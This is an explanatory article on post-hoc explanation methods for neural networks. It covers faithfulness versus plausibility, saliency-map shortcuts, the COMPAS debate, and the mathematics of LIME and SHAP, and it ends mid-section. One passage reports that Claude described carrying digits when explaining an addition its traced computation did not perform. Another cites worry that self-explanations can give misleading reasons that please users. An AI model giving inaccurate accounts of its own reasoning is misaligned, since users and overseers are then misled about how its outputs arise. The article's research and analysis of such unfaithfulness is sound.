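# Post-hoc explanations of neural network decisions: whether they describe the model or only satisfy the user

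## Why and how a neural network's decision is explained afterwards

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision, produced after the model has been trained and has made the decision. People mostly ask for one when the model is a neural network, because examining the network's internal workings is little help in understanding why it approved one loan and refused another.

A neural network is a mathematical function. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an X-ray or a loan applicant's age, income and account balance. Its output is another number or list of numbers, such as the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The network computes this output through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A training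 procedure sets the weights by adjusting them little by little, over a large collection of examples with known answers, until the outputs mostly match those answers. The weights are then fixed, and they determine the network's output for any input.

A bank could send a refused applicant a complete and exact list of its neural network's weights, but she couldn't use it to understand the decision. In a simple scoring rule that gives two points for every $1,000 in her account and one for every year in the same job, each weight belongs to one fact about her. In a typical network, her account balance feeds into every unit of the first layer, those units feed into every unit of the next, and the effect of any one weight depends on all the others. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, note that a modern system can have millions of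 interlocking variables, which are extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a form she could reason with. Developers have much the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies a model learns in training as "inscrutable to us".

How hard a model is to understand depends more on its size and entanglement than on whether it is a neural network. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a deep decision tree or a linear rule with very many features can be harder to understand than a small network. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that the best explanation of a small model is the model itself. For a large one, they propose a second, simpler "explanation model" that approximates the first. The reader then studies the approximation, so what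 she learns about the network depends on how good the approximation is. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) likewise warns, about medical imaging, that a post-hoc explanation is the output of the explanation method and not of the model.

Most of these methods are local, meaning they explain one decision at a time. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes them in general form as taking a function *f* and one input *x*₀ and returning an explanation *E*(*f*, *x*₀). Global methods try to describe the model's behaviour over all its inputs. Some researchers avoid explaining decisions afterwards by building models that give an explanation along with the prediction. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, call this approach built-in, as opposed to post-hoc.

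### Three kinds of access

A model-agnostic explanation method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. It changes the input, records how the output changes, and builds an explanation from that record. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted this property because it lets one method serve any classifier, including kinds not yet invented. However, such a method cannot distinguish between two networks that return the same output for every input, however differently they compute it, so its results describe the model's behaviour rather than its internal computation.

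Access to a network's weights makes further methods of explanation possible. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a score that is a weighted sum of pixels, *S*(*I*) = *w*ᵀ*I* + *b*, where the size of each weight in *w* gives the importance of its pixel. Near a particular image *I*₀, a weighted sum also approximates a deep network's score. The *w* in that approximation is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes slightly, and one backward pass computes all of it. Although this calculation uses the network's internals, the result is still a fact about behaviour, because it describes how the output responds to very small changes near one input. Other methods look further inside the network, at the activity of hidden units.

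Users can also ask a language model to explain its own answer. This requires no access to the model's weights and gives an explanation in plain words, but the explanation is another output of the same network, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it describes the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic researchers were able to compare the two when they traced part of the computation Claude uses to add 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that determines its last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, and learned to do arithmetic separately. They also caution that their tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

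### One refused loan, five explanations

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank's model turning down a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 a year and $4,000 in her account. The counterfactual explanation below comes from that paper. The other four explanations continue the case with invented figures.

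A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, either everywhere or only near one input. For this applicant, it might be a short rule that people in their thirties who earn about $50,000 get the loan if they hold at least about $14,000 and are refused otherwise. She can understand the rule, but its value as an explanation depends on how closely it matches the network's behavior.

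An attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to a single output. Suppose the network puts a loan applicant's chance of repaying at 42%, compared with a baseline of 60% for the average applicant. An attribution could divide the 18-point gap so that her balance lowers the estimate by 15 points and her income by 5, while her age raises it by 2.

A rationale is a part of the input presented as what mattered to the decision. Here it would be two lines of the application form, income and balance, with her age greyed out. For a model that reads text, it would be a few highlighted phrases. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) lists ways to find a rationale, one of which is to search for an altered input that keeps only the information the classification needs.

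A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the model would have given a different outcome. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that she would have got the loan with a balance of $14,000. There may be many such changes, since a higher income might also have worked. Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change that leads to the different outcome, but think that giving several counterfactuals will often help more.

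The bank could also send her a written explanation that her savings would not last through a few months without work. If a language model made the decision, it can also write the explanation, which is then called a self-explanation. This is the easiest of the five explanations to read, but it mentions unemployment, which was not among the three numbers the model received.

All five explanations could be correct, yet she would learn different things from them. The attribution shows that her balance counted most against her, but not what balance would have been enough. She can learn a sufficient balance from the counterfactual, but not how much her income mattered.

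When the input is a picture, an attribution has one number per pixel or region, and people usually view it as a saliency map, an image with the high-scoring areas highlighted. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, made saliency maps for networks they had trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the design of several published systems. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the laterality markers, which label the sides of the body. The positive and negative X-rays came from different collections with different styles of marker, so the marker was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A highlighted marker alone could have been an artefact of the mapping method, but DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the finding convincingly by swapping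 markers between positive and negative images. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

### What people want an explanation for

Post-hoc explanations have had their clearest successes in finding faults of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism, and it was 94% accurate on posts held back from training. An explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. Its accuracy on web pages about the same two subjects was 57.3%. A developer in this position can work with a rough explanation, because she can look at many cases and test any suspicion directly, as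 DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

A doctor deciding whether to rely on a model's diagnosis has one patient and little time. In another example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor compares the list with her own knowledge and accepts or rejects the prediction. She needs to know whether this particular prediction is wrong, and the list helps with that only if the error shows up as an odd symptom. If the model is wrong for reasons that look medically ordinary, the list gives her no grounds to reject the prediction.

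Someone who wants to contest a decision needs a claim she can check and, if it is false, use to challenge the decision. Lipton says explanations for this purpose should rest on falsifiable propositions and come with a way to change the decision if a proposition proves false. Suppose the bank had recorded her income wrongly. A counterfactual explanation that mentions only her balance would not reveal the mistake, though it could still tell her what to change before she applies again. Wachter and colleagues treat understanding a decision, contesting it, and getting a different one next time as separate aims.

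Some laws also require the organisation that uses a model to explain the model's decisions. The organisation has its own interests, such as protecting trade secrets and stopping applicants from gaming the system, so an explanation that meets the legal requirement may not be the one the applicant would have chosen.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) complain in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that it often remains unclear what explanation algorithms are for. They compare an explanation to a statistic, since it is a short summary of a very complicated function. A country's average income can be correct but still be a poor guide to how its poorest people live. Similarly, an attribution can be correct but irrelevant to the question a doctor or an applicant had in mind.

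### From surrogate trees to written reasons

The surrogate was the first of these forms to be applied to neural networks in general. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and fits a decision tree to its outputs. The tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases in a heart-disease dataset, but on only 85.7% in a task of recognising promoters, a type of DNA sequence. Craven and Shavlik called this agreement fidelity and reported it separately from the tree's accuracy. The distinction still matters because a tree that correctly diagnoses a patient the network got wrong gains accuracy but describes the network less faithfully.

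Simonyan and colleagues published their saliency maps in 2013. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which fits a small surrogate model around a single input. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which computes attributions with a formula from game theory, and grouped it with six earlier methods in one family. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations the same year. Industry has adopted these tools. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of responding firms already used AI. Of those, 81% used some explainability method, according to *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The most popular methods were feature importance and Shapley values, which SHAP estimates.

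Doubts about post-hoc explanations centre on whether they are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect how the model reached, or would change, its output. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which an unfaithful explanation could hide from users that a model relied on race or gender. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) found few cases where post-hoc methods had been consistently faithful, and pointed to theoretical work suggesting that this may be impossible for attributions. In 2025 Günther and colleagues showed that attributions for a single decision are informative only about sufficiently simple models, even by a weak standard that requires an explanation only to rule out some possible behaviour of the model that the prediction alone did not. Günther and colleagues have since argued for keeping the methods but attaching to each explanation a statement of what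 the reader may and may not conclude from it.

Written explanations of model decisions predate chatbots. Lipton described a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and a second, trained on remarks by human players, explained the strategy in words. Lipton noted that these explanations might not faithfully describe the first model's decisions, "however plausible they appear". A single language model can now both make a decision and explain it, on request and on almost any subject. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether these self-explanations are faithful, partly because a model may give a coherent but misleading reason that suits the user.

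In 2016, Lipton asked how anyone could prove an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing", and warned that people who tune explanations to please their readers may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. People have long explained their own decisions this way. In Lipton's example, admissions decisions are attributed to "leadership" or "originality", which disguises discrimination by race or gender. The letter to the applicant refused by the bank gives her account balance as the reason. This sounds plausible, but she cannot query the network to check whether the letter describes the model or only gives her a story she is content to accept.

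## What makes an explanation faithful, and how that differs from being convincing

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in this situation.

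### Four combinations

An explanation can be faithful, plausible, both, or neither. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a complete model for predicting whether police will arrest someone within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, for anyone with more than three, and for no one else. If it flags a 19-year-old man, his age and sex are the whole reason, so an explanation that cites them is faithful. That explanation is also plausible to anyone who knows that younger people reoffend more often.

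The saliency maps that highlighted side markers on chest X-rays were faithful, because the networks did rely on the markers, but implausible, because no radiologist would diagnose COVID-19 from one. A developer who preferred more sensible-looking maps would have missed this fault in the networks.

Lipton described a game-playing system in which a second model learns from people how to word the reasons for the moves. Jacovi and Goldberg cite systems like this as examples of explanations that are plausible but not faithful.

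Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system whose explanations are never faithful. It highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The system would still help people, because they would trust the model when the highlights looked plausible and doubt it when the highlights looked implausible. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers cannot measure faithfulness by how well users perform. Asking people to rate how faithful the explanations are is no better, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanations.

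Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had drawn a related distinction between descriptive and persuasive strategies for producing explanations. With a descriptive strategy, a researcher matches the model as closely as the form of explanation allows. With a persuasive strategy, the researcher accepts a looser match to suit the user's abilities, knowledge or preferences. For example, a researcher might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut it to 10 levels so that a person can understand it. Herman counts even this simplification as persuasive, so the word does not imply dishonesty.

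Herman worries about researchers ranking explanation methods by how users respond. People trust explanations that match what they already believe, even when those beliefs are wrong, so methods that agree with users will score well, get published and become the starting point for later methods. Herman suggests fitting the descriptive explanation first and adapting it to people in a separate step, so that researchers control the trade-off between describing the model and suiting the user.

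### A matter of degree

Any explanation simple enough to be useful leaves something out, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many papers do this, and they consider it unproductive because they expect every method to fail such a test. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for graded criteria instead. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful in one region of the input space but not in another.

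Rudin draws a harsher conclusion from the same observation. If an explanation model is wrong in one case in ten and a user cannot tell which cases those are, the user has no reason to trust any of its explanations. The disagreement is over whether anyone can find out which decisions an explanation holds for. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest stating confidence for a single decision, which would answer Rudin if a method could do it, but they left the formal criteria for others to develop.

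A surrogate that agrees with the bank's network about the refused applicant may still be unfaithful to the network. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes this point about circuits, parts of a network that researchers isolate as simpler stand-ins for the whole. A circuit can match the full model's output on one input and compute a vastly different function everywhere else.

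### Behaviour and computation

"How the model reached its decision" can mean which outputs follow from which inputs or what steps the model takes in between. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, requires the intermediate values that the explanation gives at each layer to closely match the values inside the model, over some chosen range of inputs.

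Researchers use the word "faithfulness" both for matching outputs and for matching internal mechanisms. *From Constraints to Causality* (2026) translates a two-input network into a Petri net, a kind of diagram that a computer can execute, and compares their outputs on all four possible inputs. It calls this a complete check of faithfulness for that network. *Mind The Gap* (2025) uses the word for how closely a network's internal mechanisms resemble those of a known algorithm.

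Two very small networks show the difference. Each takes two inputs that are 0 or 1, such as whether an applicant has a job (*x*₁) and whether she has savings (*x*₂). The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Network A computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1).

Network B computes *x*₁ − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | ReLU unit in A | Output of A | ReLU unit in B | Output of B |
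|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two networks each approve an applicant only if she has both a job and savings. Network A counts how many of the two she has and approves her if the count reaches two. In network B, a job produces a signal to approve, and a lack of savings cancels it. A method that uses only the outputs for the four combinations of job and savings gets the same data from both networks, so it has to explain them the same way. "Approve if she has both" is faithful to the behaviour of both networks, but "the network adds up her two advantages" is true only of A.

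More queries can help only up to a point. If the networks also accept fractions, perhaps for a half-time job and modest savings, inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 from A and 0.5 from B, so a model-agnostic method could tell them apart. But a third network, C, could compute *x*₂ − ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), starting from the savings and cancelling them if the job is missing. B and C always return the smaller of their two inputs, so no series of queries could show which of them the bank was using.

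Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. These networks violate that assumption. Under it, a method that explained B and C differently would count as unfaithful, but the method could be right if reasoning means computation.

Some researchers want explanations to ignore a network's internal computation. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) require an attribution method to give identical results for any two networks that behave identically, which they call implementation invariance. They argue that an attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, so the computation in between should not affect it. Training can also produce different weights for the same function depending on the starting weights, and they see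 no reason for the credit to change when this happens. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) still adopts the requirement.

However, a model's behaviour does not determine a single attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function that B computes, the smaller of two numbers, for the inputs 1 and 3 with a baseline of 0 and 0. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the effects of tiny changes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It gives all the credit to *x*₁, which is the smaller number along the whole line. Another method switches the inputs from their baseline values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects. It gives each input half the credit. Both methods satisfy implementation invariance, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

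Examining a network's internals does not guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate circuit, and many different circuits reproduced its behaviour without error. Even a single circuit allowed several interpretations of what its units represented. They also proposed two different algorithms and tested each by changing values inside the network and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms predicted every change correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has one ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structure. If they are right, the criteria that Méloux and colleagues tested were too weak to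 identify it.

### When behaviour is enough

The applicant may reply that she does not care about ReLU units. She wants to know whether savings would get her the loan, and the answer is the same for A and B. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position of this kind, which requires only that an explanation let people predict or control what the model does. That seems right for her purpose, provided the explanation is also informative. An auditor could also learn a lot from behaviour alone. If changing the recorded sex of an applicant never changes the output, for any combination of the other inputs, then the model does not use that entry, whatever its internal structure.

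Checking every combination is easy when there are only four, but 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible sets of answers. In practice an explanation is based on a sample of behaviour, so any prediction beyond the sample is a guess. The four outputs in the table don't show how A and B would treat a half-time job, but someone who knew the steps in each could work it out without trying it.

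Developers who modify networks also need to know the steps. If a developer switches off the ReLU unit, network A refuses everyone and network B approves everyone with a job. So the applicant's reply holds for questions about inputs the explanation has covered, but it fails for people who need to extrapolate or change the model.

### A surrogate that uses race

Rudin gives an example of how a surrogate can match a model's predictions on a sample and still explain them wrongly. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history and have no input for race. In the data Rudin has worked with, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate could rely on race and still agree with the model about most defendants. Its explanation to a defendant could then be that the model predicted his arrest because he is black. This misdescribes the model's computation, and it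 also misdescribes the model's behaviour, because it implies that changing only his race could change the prediction.

Rudin sees the same mistake in an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS is not a neural network, but its maker, Northpointe, treated the calculation as a trade secret, so outsiders had to work from its outputs. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It fitted a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the odds of an outcome from a weighted sum of factors, to predict who received a medium or high score. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, it found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive one. According to Rudin,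 ProPublica built an explanation model that used race and then accused COMPAS of using race.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to recover part of the real COMPAS calculation. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which each year of age changes the score by a fixed amount. Under that formula, the lowest scores at each age, which often belong to people with no criminal history, should lie on a straight line, but they lie on a curve. Rudin and colleagues subtracted the curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Including race hardly improved the predictions. With one method, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Northpointe replied that the guide's formula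 was only an informal description. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that the real formula does transform age.

None of this clears COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin and colleagues did not have defendants' answers to its questions about work, education and drug use, some of which could stand in for race, and they say that outsiders cannot verify their reconstruction. They also criticize ProPublica for assuming that age has a linear effect, but ProPublica's published regression uses three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The bands create a similar problem because they treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike, although the score falls steadily between those ages on Rudin and colleagues' curve. If black defendants are younger within a band, some of the effect of age could appear as an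 effect of race.

ProPublica had already answered a similar complaint from Northpointe, which renamed itself Equivant. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Equivant calls the regression models misspecified. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica says it used the regression to look for a relationship between race and high scores among otherwise similar defendants. It had also told its readers that race is not one of the 137 questions behind the scores.

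On this account the regression describes a pattern in the outputs. Rudin does not object to that, but suggests calling such results "trends" or "summary statistics" instead of explanations. ProPublica, however, originally wrote that its test "isolated the effect of race", which many readers would take to be about what drives the score. ProPublica's other main finding does not depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as higher risk. Rudin and colleagues object that this comparison ignores age and criminal history, and that a model using age alone is just as unfair by the same measure. Error rates do not show how COMPAS computes its scores, whoever is right about fairness.

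### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a fully faithful explanation of a model that is always right need not describe the world. They consider scientists who train a network to predict some phenomenon, explain the network, and present the explanation as a finding about the phenomenon. The scientists can test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither test compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works.

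The two small networks can illustrate this. Suppose a disease occurs only in people with two particular gene variants, because each variant raises the level of some protein and the disease begins when the level passes a threshold. Network A does this same calculation. Network B would also predict the disease perfectly, but a faithful account of its steps would describe the first variant as triggering the disease and the absence of the second as blocking it, even though nothing in the patient's body blocks the disease.

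Oh and Jin begin with the X-ray markers, where tests at other hospitals exposed the fault. They then consider a feature that accompanies the disease in every testable population, such as the way staff position sick patients for the image. A network that relies on the position and one that relies on the lungs would make the same predictions on every available X-ray, so collecting more of them would not help tell the networks apart. An X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would, but a researcher would have to arrange that case on purpose or alter an image to create it. To do so, she must already know something about X-rays that she cannot learn from the model or its explanation.

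Oh and Jin accept that a long record of correct predictions is a good reason to believe a model's predictions. They deny only that the record supports claims about mechanism, and they allow that faithful explanations can suggest hypotheses for scientists to check in other ways. Similarly, a faithful attribution can show that the loan applicant's low balance counted against her in the network, but not that low balances cause people to default.

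### The story a reader takes from an explanation

An explanation can say only true things and still leave its reader with a false belief about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found this problem in models with two parts: a selector that picks out some words of a text as a rationale, and a predictor that makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted such rationales as faithful because the predictor provably received no other input.

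In one of their invented examples, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, even more strongly than "disappointed". It has also learned to imitate the rationales that people mark, and people avoid naming a country as their reason. So "Iran" pushes the selector towards a negative verdict, but the selector passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative". Although the predictor received only that word, replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would have reversed the result, and no reader would guess this from the rationale.

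A selector can also convey the answer through the pattern of its choices, for instance by picking words near the beginning of a text for one answer and near the end for the other. To test for this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. The classifier correctly predicted the decisions of one system, on film reviews, 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They note that the predictor could have used this pattern, but that the result does not prove it did.

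Jacovi and Goldberg use two terms from social science to describe the problem. Causal attribution is the chain of events that someone says led to a decision. Social attribution is the intent that people read into that chain. People read a rationale as if a person had marked it, either as a summary to decide from or as evidence for a decision already made. They call a faithful explanation aligned if the model behaves the way the explanation leads readers to believe it does.

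Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish alignment from plausibility, because a reader can understand a decision and still think it was a bad one. If she correctly learned that the word "Iran" had led the model to label the review negative, the explanation would be aligned even if she found the decision outrageous. Their other paper had ruled out involving people in evaluating faithfulness, but evaluating alignment requires people, because only readers can show what they take an explanation to mean. Researchers can then test on the model whether that interpretation is correct, without asking anyone's opinion.

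To fix this, Jacovi and Goldberg change the order of the steps. The predictor decides from the full text, the selector then picks the words, and a final step checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. Readers can then safely take the rationale as evidence that supports the decision, but not as the reason for it. If the predictor calls the review negative because of "Iran", but would also call the single word "disappointed" negative, then "disappointed" passes the check.

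## How LIME and SHAP produce an explanation

LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular model-agnostic methods. Both run the model on altered copies of one input and use the outputs to calculate a number for each feature. They alter the input in different ways and combine the outputs with different formulas, so they can give different numbers for the same decision even when neither contains a mistake.

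### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. These are words in a text and super-pixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in an image. The explanation refers only to these parts, though the model itself may use something less readable, such as long lists of numbers that encode each word. Suppose a classifier judges the four-word film review "slow but very moving". LIME represents the review as (1, 1, 1, 1), with a 1 for each word present.

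LIME then makes many altered copies of the review, randomly choosing for each one how many parts to keep and then which ones. For example, (1, 0, 0, 1) keeps only the first and last parts, "slow moving". LIME runs the classifier on each copy and records the estimated probability that the review is positive. The time this takes depends mostly on how fast the model runs. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

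LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, so a copy with one word missing gets more weight than a copy with three words missing. It then fits a linear model to the weighted copies. This model adds a fixed amount to its prediction for each part that is present, and those amounts are the attributions. LIME allows only a few attributions to be nonzero, which keeps the explanation short.

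In symbols, LIME looks for

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*) ]

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the input, and *g* is a candidate explanation from a family *G* of simple models. The term *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*:

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) = Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Each *z*′ is a string of ones and zeros, and *z* is the altered input it stands for. The bracket is the difference between the model's output and the explanation's prediction. The weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²), where *D* is the distance between the altered input and the original. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and so how large a neighbourhood the explanation describes.

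The term Ω(*g*) penalises complexity. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if *g* uses at most *K* parts and to infinity otherwise. Trying every set of *K* parts would take too long, so LIME chooses them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of the chosen parts by weighted least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can fail in two ways. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which no selection of patches can express. A model may also be so nonlinear near the input that no linear model approximates it well there. For that case, they suggest measuring how well *g* fits the sampled copies and reporting the result to the user.

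### SHAP: credit averaged over every order

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains the difference between the model's output for this input and an average output. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players, treating the features as the players and the output as the winnings.

The formula needs a value *v*(*S*) for every set *S* of features. It stands for the output one would expect from the model when knowing only the features in *S*. With no features known, *v*(∅) is the model's average output over some background data. With all of them known, it is the actual output *f*(*x*). Adding the features one at a time leads from the first value to the second, and each feature gets credit for the change it brings. That change depends on which features came before it, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

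φᵢ = Σ over *S* not containing *i* of [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The first bracket is the share of the *d*! possible orders of the features in which exactly the features in the set *S* come before feature *i*, where *d* is the number of features and |*S*| is the number in *S*. The second bracket is the change from adding *i* to *S*.

In any single order, the changes lead from *v*(∅) to *f*(*x*), so they add up to *f*(*x*) − *v*(∅), and so do their averages across orders. This is why the invented attribution for the refused loan applicant divided the whole 18-point gap between her 42% and the average applicant's 60%. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they prove that only Shapley values combine it with two others. The first is that any feature missing from the input gets an attribution of zero. The second, consistency, means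 that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall.

An exact calculation needs *v* for all 2^*d* sets, which is more than a billion for 30 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore works from a sample of sets and fits a linear model to them, as LIME does. They derived the weights for which this regression gives the Shapley values:

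π(*S*) = (*d* − 1) / [ C(*d*, |*S*|) · |*S*| · (*d* − |*S*|) ]

C(*d*, |*S*|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the linear model to match the average output and the actual output exactly. Among the other sets, the weight is largest for those with almost no features or almost all of them, whereas LIME gives high weight only to copies that keep almost all features.

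### What it means to switch a feature off

Most models cannot accept a missing input, so both methods need a substitute for it. LIME deletes a word or paints a super-pixel grey, while SHAP uses values from other records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To find the value of knowing only her payment history, SHAP keeps that entry, fills in savings and loan size from other people's records, and averages the model's outputs.

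Mixing records can produce records of people who could not exist. If a background record belongs to a 60-year-old with 35 years in the same job, SHAP may give that job history to a 32-year-old, who would have been hired before she was born. The training data contained nobody like her, so the network was never trained to give a sensible output for her, but SHAP still includes that output in the average. LIME has the same problem when it covers parts of a photograph with grey patches.

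Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids such mixtures in principle because it averages only over inputs that fit the known features. It would complete a 32-year-old's record only with job histories that 32-year-olds have. Those averages are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee offer a simpler approximation that treats the features as independent and fills in the missing ones from all the background data. The strict version is called conditional, and the approximation is called marginal or interventional. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent.

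But the conditional version can wrongly credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, in a population where both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The average output is 1/2, and the input to explain is (1, 1). Learning that *x*₂ is 1 reveals that *x*₁ is 1 too, so the conditional version gives each feature 1/4. The marginal version gives *x*₁ the full 1/2 and *x*₂ nothing. That describes the model correctly, but the calculation has to use the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur.

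Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that some versions of the Shapley value credit features that the model never uses. They conclude that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning because it holds separately for each definition of *v*, and the definitions give very different results. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a feature with a coefficient of zero has the same conditional Shapley value as the feature it is correlated with.

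### Three correct answers about one function

Networks A and B both output 1 for an applicant with a job and savings, written (1, 1), and 0 for the other three combinations. LIME and SHAP can give different attributions for this function, for example when the applicant has both and all four combinations are equally common.

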